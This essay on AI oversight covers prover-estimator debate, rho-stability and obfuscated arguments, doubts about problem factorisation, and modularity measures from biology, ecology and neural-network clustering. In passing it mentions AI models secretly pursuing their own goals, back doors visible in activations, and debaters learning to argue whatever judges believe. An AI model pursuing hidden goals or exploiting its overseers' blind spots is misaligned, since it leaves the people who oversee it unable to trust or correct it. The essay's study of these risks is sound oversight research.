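The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and are highest when the person judges. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply a 90% chance for the claim. A prover that said 30% was too low gains 0.6 times that round's stake on average.

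The estimator can counter an obfuscated argument just by assigning probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. If one of q subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being the false one. The prover can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong, so it receives almost no reward.

An honest prover can win by telling the truth and always choosing the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong. An estimator that starts out wrong must either stay wrong until a person judges, or change its answer earlier and be penalized for the inconsistency.

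With some arguments, though, the estimator can reject a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. Suppose the prover supports a true claim with 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. The estimator replies that exactly one is false but that it doesn't know which. This gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is nearly right, and the conclusion no chance. The prover can challenge only one subclaim, where the estimator is off by one percentage point.

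The ρ-stability condition excludes such arguments. Take the true answers z to the subclaims, and replace them with random answers z′ that may be correlated in any way, provided that no individual answer is wrong with probability greater than ε. If M is the rule that combines the answers, the argument is ρ-stable at that point when

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε

for every ε above zero. Each subclaim therefore has its own small chance of error, and ρ limits how far these can add up, much as Simon's weak links can add up across a large building.

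An earlier preprint stated the condition using the probability that one subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. This caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability for each subclaim, as above.

The guarantee consists of completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful, if the argument is ρ-stable and the prover can answer every subquestion in it. Soundness limits a dishonest prover's reward. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward at or below the prover's share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small slack η. Soundness requires neither of the conditions for completeness, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The protocol will reject some correct arguments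 because it doesn't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

The estimator's size grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η², so q has to stay small. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, not a usable way to build one, because the construction needs the true answers at every step. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way.

### Three arguments compared

Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies find this. To overturn the majority, at least two of the eight have to be wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε. The argument is stable with ρ = 4, as it is with 400 favourable studies out of 600.

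Suppose a conclusion needs all of q claims, and all of them are true. Mistaking one claim for false is enough to overturn the conclusion. If exactly one claim is mistaken for false, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each claim has a 1/q probability of error but the conclusion is certainly wrong. This gives ρ = q, the worst possible value. If one of the claims is actually false, the conjunction can come out true only if there is an error about that claim, so ρ = 1.

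The third case is a correct proof of 1,024 steps, split in half ten times. Each split produces two claims that must both be true, so ρ is only 2. But the depth is 10, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. The slack η must be smaller than this to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones, and a slack that small multiplies the estimator's size by more than four million.

The conditions become just as demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that training that reaches the right equilibrium gives correct answers more than 95% of the time if stability and answerability each fail on at most 0.01/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For this proof, each condition can fail on about five questions in a million.

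*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic computes ρ from the structure of the argument, and the defender loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and doesn't need to know which answers are false. Each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and this bound holds for every question, not just on average.

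| Argument | Claims at the bottom | ρ | Depth | Prover's guaranteed reward | Minimum chance of catching a false answer (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 studies, 8 favourable | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 12 claims, all true and all needed | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1/144 | 1/12 |
| Three layers of 12-way majorities, each split 8 to 4 | 1,728 | 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| 1,024-step proof, halved repeatedly | 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 1/1,024 |

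The layered majorities have more claims at the bottom than the proof does, but need far less checking. Catching a false answer with 95% probability would take about 190 debates for the layered majorities and about 3,070 for the proof. The proof has only 1,024 steps, so the judge would do better to read them all.

Li and colleagues prove that any method, however clever, that learns the truth only by consulting human judgement needs a number of consultations proportional to ρ^d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check exact arguments in a formal language such as Lean, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

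Stability is a property of the argument, and the same kind of argument can be stable in one case and fragile in another. With 50 favourable studies out of 99, a single error reverses the majority, so ρ rises to 50. A conclusion may have several arguments for it, and the prover needs only one that is stable. In the payment example, the prover might offer a long trace through the code or a set of overlapping tests. But it can't make a fragile argument stable just by combining the answers with a majority vote, because the combining rule has to give the right conclusion whenever the answers are right. A majority vote would approve a payment system that passed only eight of twelve tests, which isn't enough to make it correct.

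### Must the network match the argument?

Completeness requires one prover that can answer every subquestion in the argument. Li and colleagues keep this condition in their protocol and call it "solvability". This condition is the most likely place for a hidden assumption about the network.

Formally, the theory doesn't assume near-decomposability. A gigantic lookup table would meet its condition, and so would a network in which every neuron strongly affects every other. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, the protocol restarts the prover with the rest of the debate hidden, so the prover can't adapt its evidence to what it has already said. The protocol therefore doesn't rely on weak links inside the network to keep the prover's answers independent of one another.

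In practice, the condition requires a lot of what the network has learned. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check. The experts' concepts may come from long experience rather than from simpler principles. A model might likewise predict correctly, from thousands of similar repairs, that a change will stop simultaneous payments from blocking one another. It might still be unable to determine whether one particular payment can be waiting when another takes its lock, and it would then lose the debate despite being right about the change.

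The theory assumes that the model's abilities divide along the same lines as the argument. This differs from assuming weak coupling inside the network. A separable network could still fail on most of the subquestions because its concepts don't match the ones in the argument.

Inspecting the network could also help with obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the flaw. An overseer who could read that belief from a model's activations wouldn't need to find the flaw. Li and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule this out, since it assumes a checker whose only source of truth is human judgement. This might work even in a tangled network, as with an activation pattern that reveals back doors.

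### Do hard problems divide?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that problem factorisation, the division of a problem into small tasks for separate people, works on as wide a range of problems as oversight requires. He accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But a recursive method has to divide every subproblem, and one that doesn't divide well may be enough to make the method fail. His evidence comes largely from human organisations. In his experience, even startups of about twenty people with a shared goal have plenty of trouble coordinating.

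He also expects bad ideas to spread through a tree of assistants. An assistant far down the tree might ignore the question and send up an urgent warning. If the assistants at each layer pass on whatever they find persuasive, the messages that reach the top of a vast tree will be extremely persuasive, whether or not they are true.

One reply is that organisations struggle mainly because their members have different interests, a problem that copies of one person would not have. Amplification can also devote practically unlimited free labour to coordination. Wentworth answers that people with a common goal still have to work out whose contribution was useful, which is hard even when nobody is trying to take credit.

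Another reply is that something close to brute force might work if the tree is large enough. A tree that branches in two at each of a hundred levels has about 10³⁰ people at the bottom. Wentworth responds that you could also have each person imitate a transistor, arrange them into a computer and run an AI program on it. Every task would be trivial, but the program would be no safer than before. This seems right, and it limits what task decomposability can do for oversight, because splitting a computation into steps that people can carry out doesn't give them a way to judge whether its result is safe to use.

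The objection is a bigger problem for amplification than for debate. Debate needs only an argument that a judge can check in pieces, like the formal proof of the payment repair. The objection applies more to debate when the evidence for an answer is an expert's trained perception, because the debaters may not be able to break that evidence into small claims.

### Judgements that stay hard

Each of these protocols ends with a person judging the last subclaim, and in the theorems that judgement counts as the truth. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) question this for the important task of estimating, from a body of AI-generated research, whether the next AI model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. One subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a different model, built to misbehave, reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree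 about that as much as they do about the whole task. Dividing the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

Judging each piece correctly can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is safe. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, the probability could be 10%.

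Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. That is slightly too harsh on prover-estimator debate, since ρ-stability allows for any pattern of correlation. If the conclusion rests on a majority of the ten papers and all ten agree, ρ is 2, and the conclusion is wrong with probability at most 20%. But this is weak assurance for a decision about a dangerous system, and it holds only if each paper's chance of being wrong really was 10%. The estimator can also represent the shared theory explicitly, because it assigns probabilities to combinations of answers, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten papers to more than a billion for thirty.

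Errors that all human judges share are worse, because the protocol cannot detect them. The debaters learn to argue for whatever the judges consistently believe.

Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights and training data as another source of correlation. Near-decomposability wouldn't help here, because a hundred assistants copied from one model are likely to share its mistakes, however neatly its network divides.

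One of their proposals is to shrink the body of evidence. An AI agent would produce a few new studies to capture the findings of a large set of papers, and researchers would score them by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer correlations to untangle. A good score would mean that the new studies were faithful to the papers, but they could still repeat a mistake that all the papers shared.

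## How biologists and ecologists measure weak coupling

An overseer who wants to inspect a network one part at a time needs to know how strongly the parts affect one another. Biologists face the same problem with cells, and ecologists with food webs. Some of their measures count the links between groups. Others track how changing one part affects the rest of a system, or whether a disturbance dies out and how far it spreads. A system can look separable by one measure but not by another, so "nearly decomposable" has little meaning unless the measure is specified.

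### Counting links

Modularity Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004, is the share of a network's links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

where the sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside a group, and d is the number of link ends attached to that group's nodes.

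Take two triangles joined by a single link. The network has seven links, three of them inside each triangle. Each triangle has seven link ends, six from its own links and one from the bridge. So

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.357

Six of the seven links (86%) are inside the triangles, but we would expect half of all links to be there by chance. If you put all six nodes in one group, Q is zero.

The number of within-group links expected by chance depends on the null model, the randomised network used for comparison. The formula above assumes that each node keeps its number of links but that the links join nodes at random. A simpler null model gives every pair of nodes the same probability of a link. Both give Q = 0.357 for the two triangles, but they can differ for other networks. If four nodes, all linked to one another, are joined by a single link to a chain of four more, the first null model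 gives Q = 0.355 and the second gives 0.40, because the second doesn't account for the larger number of link ends in the tightly linked group. Newman argues in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* for keeping the number of links per node roughly as it is, since real networks rarely look like the simpler model.

A bigger problem is that researchers usually search for the grouping with the highest Q, and this finds groups even in random networks. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, considers 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. If you split the nodes at random into seven equal groups, you would expect about eight links inside each. But there are so many possible splits that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each group. That split has a Q of about 0.5,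 higher than for the two triangles. According to Fortunato and Barthélemy, a Q above 0.3 to 0.4 usually indicates real modules.

A measured Q therefore needs to be compared with the best Q that a search finds in random networks, and this benchmark depends on the network's density. Guimerà and colleagues' approximate formula gives a benchmark of about 0.63 for a very large random network with an average of four links per node, but only about 0.07 for one with an average of a hundred. A Q of 0.3 would be far above the benchmark for the denser network but below it for the sparser one.

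Searching for the highest Q can also miss obvious groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy imagine 30 clusters arranged in a ring. Each cluster has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link to the cluster on either side. The correct grouping scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters in pairs scores 0.888, so the search returns 15 groups instead of 30. With only 20 of the same clusters in the ring, the correct grouping scores higher.

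They call this the resolution limit. Suppose two groups are joined by one link, and each has one link to the rest of the network. The groups can merge in this way if each has fewer than √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole network. In a network with a billion links, the limit is about 22,000. If the groups have more links to their surroundings, the limit can reach a quarter of all the links in the network. So a search for the highest Q might report a few large modules in a network that has thousands of small ones.

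Q also detects only one kind of structure, groups with dense links inside and sparse links between them. *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks* (2024) generalises the formula so that researchers can test for another arrangement of their choice. Neither version shows what a link does, and neither does normalised cut, a related score that researchers apply to neural networks. The faint signal between the audit detector and the code generator in the earlier example would barely change any of these scores.

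### Changing one part and measuring the others

Yang separates near-decomposability of structure from near-decomposability of behaviour, and had found no earlier network research on the second. Cell biologists had been measuring something close to it to learn which proteins control which others. But a drug that blocks protein A soon alters B, then C, and eventually much of the cell, so the raw measurements don't show whether A acts on C directly.

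Modular response analysis works back from these widespread changes to the direct connections. The researcher divides the system into modules with one measured output each, disturbs them in turn, and waits for the system to settle before measuring every output. The global response, R, is how much an output changes once everything else has adjusted. The local response, r, is how much it would change if the rest of the system stayed fixed. Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity*, give the equation that connects them:

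Σₖ rᵢₖRₖⱼ = 0, with rᵢᵢ = −1

Here rᵢₖ is the percentage change in module i's output for each 1% change in module k's, and Rₖⱼ is the change in module k's output after disturbance j.

Suppose that disturbing A raises A's output by 10%, B's by 5% and C's by 2.5%. Disturbing B raises B's output by 10% and C's by 5%, and leaves A unchanged. B's direct effect on C is therefore 5/10 = 0.5, so the 5% rise in B in the first experiment accounts for all of the 2.5% rise in C. This means A affects C only through B.

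A local response directly measures coupling. According to *A Hidden Feedback in Signaling Cascades Is Revealed*, a change shrinks as it passes from one module to the next if the value is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

The method works only if the researcher can disturb the other modules without directly affecting the one whose inputs she is studying. Lill and colleagues call this the insulation condition and illustrate its failure with a pathway in which an enzyme, MEK, activates a protein, ERK. Prabakaran and colleagues had rebuilt the pathway in a test tube from purified proteins, so the only regulatory connection ran from MEK to ERK. The analysis indicated that ERK activates MEK when they varied the total amount of ERK, but that ERK inhibits MEK when they varied an enzyme that deactivates ERK.

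The inhibition has a physical explanation, since inactive ERK binds to active MEK and makes it unavailable. The activation is an error that arises because a MEK molecule bound to an ERK molecule belongs to both modules, so changing the amount of ERK disturbs both at once. Lill and colleagues correct for this by also measuring the bound pairs and redefining each module's output to account for them, though they say the correction won't work for every network.

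The length of the experiment also matters. In *Modeling unveils sex differences of signaling networks in mouse embryonic stem cells*, each disturbance lasted 30 minutes, which was long enough for the signalling proteins to settle but too short for the cell to change its gene activity extensively. A much longer experiment would have mixed the signalling response with the effects of changed gene activity.

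Biologists may also have to guess how strong a disturbance was. *Inference of a three-gene network underpinning epidermal stem cell development* assumes that a partly disabled gene kept 25% of its activity, although only a range of 0 to 50% was justified.

### Loads that slow the driver

ERK's capture of MEK is an example of retroactivity, the effect of a downstream part on the part that drives it. Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag (2008), in *Modular cell biology*, compare retroactivity to connecting a second water tank to the outlet of a first. The second tank changes the pressure at that outlet, even though water is supposed to flow only one way.

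In cells, a protein can control a gene by binding to a site on the DNA. While it is bound it isn't free to do anything else, so adding binding sites downstream drains the supply. For a protein at free concentration X, Del Vecchio and colleagues measure the effect as

R = 1 / [1 + (1 + X/k)² / (p/k)]

where p is the concentration of binding sites and k is low if the protein binds tightly. (This R is separate from the global response above.) Once binding has settled, the free protein's concentration changes at 1 − R times the rate it would in isolation. If X and p both equal k, then R is 0.2 and the protein responds at 80% of its normal speed. With a hundred times as many binding sites, R is 0.96 and the speed falls to 4%.

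The protein's final level need not change, because slowing its approach to equilibrium doesn't move the equilibrium. Modular response analysis uses measurements taken after the system has settled, so it could miss a large back-effect that measuring the protein every minute would reveal.

Mishra, Rivera and colleagues, in *A load driver device for engineering modularity in biological networks*, measured the effect in yeast. Downstream load delayed an engineered circuit's response by 76% and cut its bandwidth (the range of signal frequencies it could follow) by 25%. They then placed a device between the circuit and its load. The device had very fast internal reactions, and it restored almost all of the lost performance. Like the Simon–Ando theorem, it relies on a separation between fast and slow processes. The result shows that engineers can sometimes add insulation to a system that lacks it.

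### Modules that the wiring does not show

Modular response analysis requires the researcher to choose the modules beforehand. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, looked for modules in a system's behaviour instead. They studied the gap genes, which help lay out the body segments of a fruit fly embryo. The main four are *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, and they regulate one another so densely that their wiring has no clusters. Q would not reveal modules here, because if all four genes are linked to one another, splitting them into two pairs gives a Q of −0.17, which is lower than the score for a single group.

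Verd and colleagues used a mathematical model that reproduces measured gene activity along the middle of the embryo. They deleted one gene at a time from the model and simulated what followed. For each position, they then measured how far the activity of the four genes departed from the full model's, adding up the differences over eight time points. In each of three regions, one gene turned out to be unnecessary:

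| Distance from the front of the embryo | Gene the model can do without | Genes in the remaining circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* |

The three circuits have the same pattern of connections, with different strengths, and they behave differently. The front circuit holds the boundaries between areas of gene activity in place, while the rear one makes them drift forward. The middle circuit is close to a tipping point and does both, switching from one to the other at 52% of the embryo's length. In the model, making *Krüppel* repress *hunchback* slightly more strongly moves the tipping point forward. The front circuit contains the same connection, but its boundaries stay fixed.

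This may explain a difference between species. In a scuttle fly, the drifting boundaries begin at about 40%, yet the basic arrangement of the areas is much the same as in the fruit fly. One aspect of the network's behaviour seems able to evolve while another stays the same, although they depend on overlapping genes. Any two of the circuits share two of their three genes, and *Krüppel* belongs to all three circuits.

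Verd and colleagues deleted the genes in a fitted model, not in living embryos, and the rear circuit matches the full model only as far as the 63% position. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because no position in the embryo has more than three of these genes active during the period they studied, so the deleted gene was largely doing little there anyway.

That limitation is relevant to inspecting neural networks, because a network might look tangled overall and still use only a small, separable part of itself on any one input. Finding such parts should also be easier than in flies. Verd and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by its need for a working model of the whole system. An AI developer has the system itself and can run it again with any part removed.

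They also describe a computer search for gene networks that can do two different jobs. Some of the networks it found had a separate circuit for each job, while in others the same genes and connections did both. Most fell in between, with partly overlapping circuits.

Overlap between modules makes deletion experiments harder to interpret. Verd and colleagues cite research on a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, in which several overlapping modules can each reproduce the behaviour of the whole network. Disabling one might change nothing because the others still produce the same behaviour. So a small response to a deletion can be a sign of redundancy, and doesn't prove that the deleted part was independent of the rest.

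### When a disturbance grows

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a large community of species would recover from a small disturbance. He imagined S species, each affecting any other with probability C. The effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and each species limits its own growth with strength d. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives his condition for recovery:

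σ√(SC) < d

The reason lies in the eigenvalues of the table of interactions, which are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) explains that the eigenvalues of a large random table fill a disk, which here has its centre at −d and a radius of σ√(SC). If the disk extends past zero, some disturbance will grow.

Suppose C is 0.1, σ is 0.3 and d is 1. Increasing the number of species from 100 to 120 raises σ√(SC) from 0.95 to 1.04, which is above d, so the community no longer recovers. The individual interactions are no stronger in the larger community, so this is another case in which many weak links add up.

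The limit depends heavily on the signs of the two effects in each interaction. With the values above, it is about 110 species if the effects are random. *Stability of Ecological Systems* also gives conditions for other communities. If every interaction is between a predator and its prey, so that one species gains what the other loses, the limit rises to about 840. If every interaction benefits both species, it falls to about 42. All three communities have equally dense links of the same typical strength, so a measure that ignored signs would give them the same value.

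May's criterion also shows why dividing a community into compartments may not make it more stable. Suppose 200 species divide into two separate compartments of 100, with the total number of interactions unchanged. Each compartment has half as many species, but the chance that any two of them interact doubles. SC therefore stays the same, and so does the stability limit. In this calculation, compartments help only if the division also removes or weakens interactions.

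Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) used more general mathematics in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* and found that modular structure can moderately stabilise a community, but only for particular parameter values. The opposite structure, in which most interactions are between groups, can greatly destabilise it.

Field studies seem more favourable. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* reviews research on microbial communities, mostly in soil, and finds strong agreement that more modular networks are more stable, with one exception. But some of the studies it reviews use modularity as a measure of stability, so they can't be evidence that modularity leads to stability.

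Stability isn't the same as weak coupling, because raising d from 1 to 10 would stabilise the 120-species community without changing any link between species. An overseer would probably care more about how far a change in one part spreads.

Gilarranz and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact*, directly tested how a disturbance spreads. They kept springtails, tiny soil animals, in networks of linked local populations, disturbed one population and tracked the effect on the others. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the disturbed population's module. In a model of the same system, more modular networks supported fewer animals overall when nothing disturbed them, but even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection to make up for this.

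The experimenters set up these networks, so the result shows that modules can contain damage, but not that natural communities have such modules. Martins, Garcia-Callejas and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The propagation of disturbances in ecological networks* that it is still largely unknown how far ecological disturbances spread.

### Why modularity evolves

*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* gives the usual explanation for why modularity is useful. Modules tend to contain disturbances, so evolution can improve one part without spoiling the rest. But this mainly benefits later generations, and selection acts on how well an organism does now. Two sets of computer simulations suggest more immediate causes of modularity.

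Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved simulated logic circuits and small neural networks. Under a fixed goal, these usually had no clear modules. But when Kashtan and Alon repeatedly switched between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways, the circuits evolved modules that matched those subproblems. For example, one goal was to detect whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. The other goal replaced "and" with "or".

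Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that modules evolved in simulated neural networks even when the goal never changed, when they selected the networks both for performance and for having few connections. Selecting for performance alone produced much less modular networks.

Penalizing connections makes a network sparser, and Guimerà and colleagues found that sparse networks score higher on Q even when their links are random. A fair test of this second finding would therefore use random networks with equally few connections for comparison. Clune and colleagues also observed that the modules tended to match the separate halves of the task, which sparseness alone wouldn't explain.

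Ordinary language model training doesn't closely resemble either simulation. The goal of predicting text stays fixed, and although the text contains many tasks with shared subproblems, they arrive mixed together instead of alternating. Developers often penalise large weights, but this usually leaves almost every connection in place. The simulations therefore give little reason to expect such training to produce modules by itself. The usefulness of being able to change one skill without harming others also gives little reason to expect modules, since the gap gene network seems to allow something similar without any clusters in its wiring.

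### What a measurement on a neural network should specify

Suppose a researcher reports that, in the model that edits payment code, the neurons for database queries are weakly coupled to the neurons for timing. Other researchers would need to know four more things to check or reuse that result.

A researcher who reports weak coupling in a trained network has to say which parts she compared. They might be neurons or patterns of activation, and they might overlap, as the fly's circuits do. She also has to say how she found them, because a search through enough possible groupings will find some that look separate by chance. Testing the groups on inputs that weren't used to choose them would guard against this.

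She should describe the perturbation just as exactly. Setting neurons to zero is a large change, and because the network isn't linear, a 1% change might give a different result. Unlike a biologist with a partly disabled gene, she can set the size of the change precisely. But if the two groups share neurons, changing one group directly changes the other, and she may repeat the mistake about MEK and ERK.

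A researcher who measures coupling in a trained network should also say whether she measured it over one pass through the layers, a whole answer or further training. Within a single pass through a standard language model, signals run only from earlier layers to later ones, and reading a neuron's output doesn't use it up, so there is no retroactivity, meaning that later components don't affect the earlier ones that feed them. Later layers can affect earlier ones once the model takes its own output as input.

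Finally, she needs a null model that fits her question. To test whether the grouping is stronger than chance, she could shuffle the weights while keeping each neuron's total connection strength. To test whether training produced the grouping, she could compare the model with its untrained version. For a perturbation, she could compare the group with random groups of the same size. If disabling 200 database neurons changes the timing neurons' activations by 2%, that looks like weak coupling when disabling random groups of 200 equally active neurons changes them by 15%. If disabling the random groups also changes them by 2%, the database neurons are no more separate from the timing neurons than other neurons are.

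## Clusters in the weights of neural networks

Weights are the easiest part of a trained network to measure, since the developer has a copy of every one. A researcher can treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links, and look for groups of neurons that are strongly linked to each other but weakly linked to the rest of the network. Daniel Filan, who hoped to make networks modular enough to understand, led an early attempt to find out how modular they already were.

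### The normalised cut

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) scored groupings of neurons by their normalised cut, or n-cut. Each group gets a fraction: the total weight of the links that leave it, divided by the total weight of the link ends attached to its neurons. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all the groups. All weights are taken as absolute values.

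In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one link, each triangle has seven link ends, one of which belongs to that link. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. Dividing by the number of groups gives 1/7, the chance that a link end picked at random from a randomly chosen group belongs to a link that leaves the group. A lower n-cut means a more separable network.

There are far too many possible groupings to check them all, so Filan and colleagues used a shortcut called spectral clustering:

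1. Choose the number of groups, k.
2. Give every neuron k numbers, calculated so that strongly linked neurons get similar ones. (These come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights.)
3. Treat the numbers as coordinates, and sort the neurons into k groups of nearby points.

For the two triangles, the calculation assigns 1, 1 and 0.59 to the nodes of one triangle, and −1, −1 and −0.59 to the nodes of the other. The bridge connects the nodes with values 0.59 and −0.59.

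Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that partitioning methods return the requested number of groups even when the network has no such groups. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer at random, clustered the result, and repeated this 50 times. The shuffled networks contain the same weights, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50, the difference comes from how training arranged the weights.

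### Trained networks against shuffled ones

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this study superseded, used four groups and 320 shuffles. Its networks were small and fully connected (every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer). Ten were trained on each of three sets of images, then pruned to remove 90% of their weights. All ten trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) were more clusterable than all their shuffles, as were seven of the ten trained on MNIST (handwritten digits). Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

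Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised these counts to ten, ten and nine. This was surprising because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others, so one might expect it to spread connections out.

Even so, the 2020 study called its trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout had the lowest average n-cut, 1.73 out of a possible 4, which means that about 43% of the link weight attached to a typical group led out of it. The figure was about 60% in untrained networks and is 14% in the two triangles.

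The 2021 study used 12 groups. It also added convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, in both a small design and a larger one called VGG. The table gives average results after pruning.

| Network and images | Dropout | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | no | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
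| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | no | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | yes | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | no | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | yes | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | no | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | yes | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Without pruning, the fully connected networks were still more clusterable than their shuffles, but by a smaller margin. VGG was not more clusterable than its shuffles with dropout alone, and was reliably so only with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues note that dropout, unlike pruning, is standard practice for such networks.

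The odd value of 3.60 may be an artefact. Filan and colleagues retrained some networks that scored near zero only because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Shuffling could disconnect neurons in a similar way.

They also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but some only slightly. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.13, compared with an average of 4.19 for its shuffles. The weights are clearly not arranged at random, but a difference of 1.4% would hardly help anyone inspect the network one cluster at a time.

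### What makes weights cluster

Gradient descent does not produce clusters by itself. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, too many to memorise, the networks ended up no more clusterable than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. With only 3,000 such images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every shuffled copy. So clusters appeared when the networks learned the labels, even though the labels were meaningless.

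Filan and colleagues also tested whether a separable task leads to a separable network. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were always the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other they were different and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately before combining them. After pruning, the networks that added digits had n-cuts 0.72 below those of their shuffled versions, against 0.11 for the networks that named the digit. With pictures of clothing, the gap was only slightly larger for the separable task (0.41 against 0.35), and the n-cut for that task was higher. This is some evidence that separable tasks encourage separable networks, but the effect is unreliable.

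A different kind of separability had no such effect. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images whose vertical lines the network had to count. The n-cut for the mixture fell between the n-cuts for the two sets alone. It should have been lower than both if separate regions of the network had specialised in the two kinds of image.

They then trained for clusterability directly, by adding a penalty that falls as the network becomes easier to divide. In small pruned networks, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the share of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles rose from four in ten to seven in ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, a loss they describe as small, although it means that errors rose by more than half.

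A method that took less compute worked better. It assigned neurons to ten groups at random before training, strengthened the weights within groups and weakened the rest. After training on MNIST and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of the usual 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. The method had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks.

### Why weight clusters can mislead

A network's n-cut can change without any change in what the network does. For example, one common type of neuron outputs its total input when that total is positive and zero otherwise. If you multiply all its incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the total) by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the rest of the network receives exactly the same signal.

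Suppose input x₁ feeds neuron h₁ and input x₂ feeds neuron h₂. Neuron h₁ feeds both outputs, y₁ and y₂, while h₂ feeds only y₂. If all five weights are 1, putting x₁, h₁ and y₁ in one group and x₂, h₂ and y₂ in the other gives an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Multiplying h₁'s incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten lowers the n-cut to 0.03. The groups now look almost independent, yet y₂ still depends on x₁ exactly as much as on x₂. When Filan and colleagues trained networks for clusterability, they prevented this false improvement by fixing the overall size of each neuron's incoming weights. Their main measurements on fully connected networks used the weights as training had left them.

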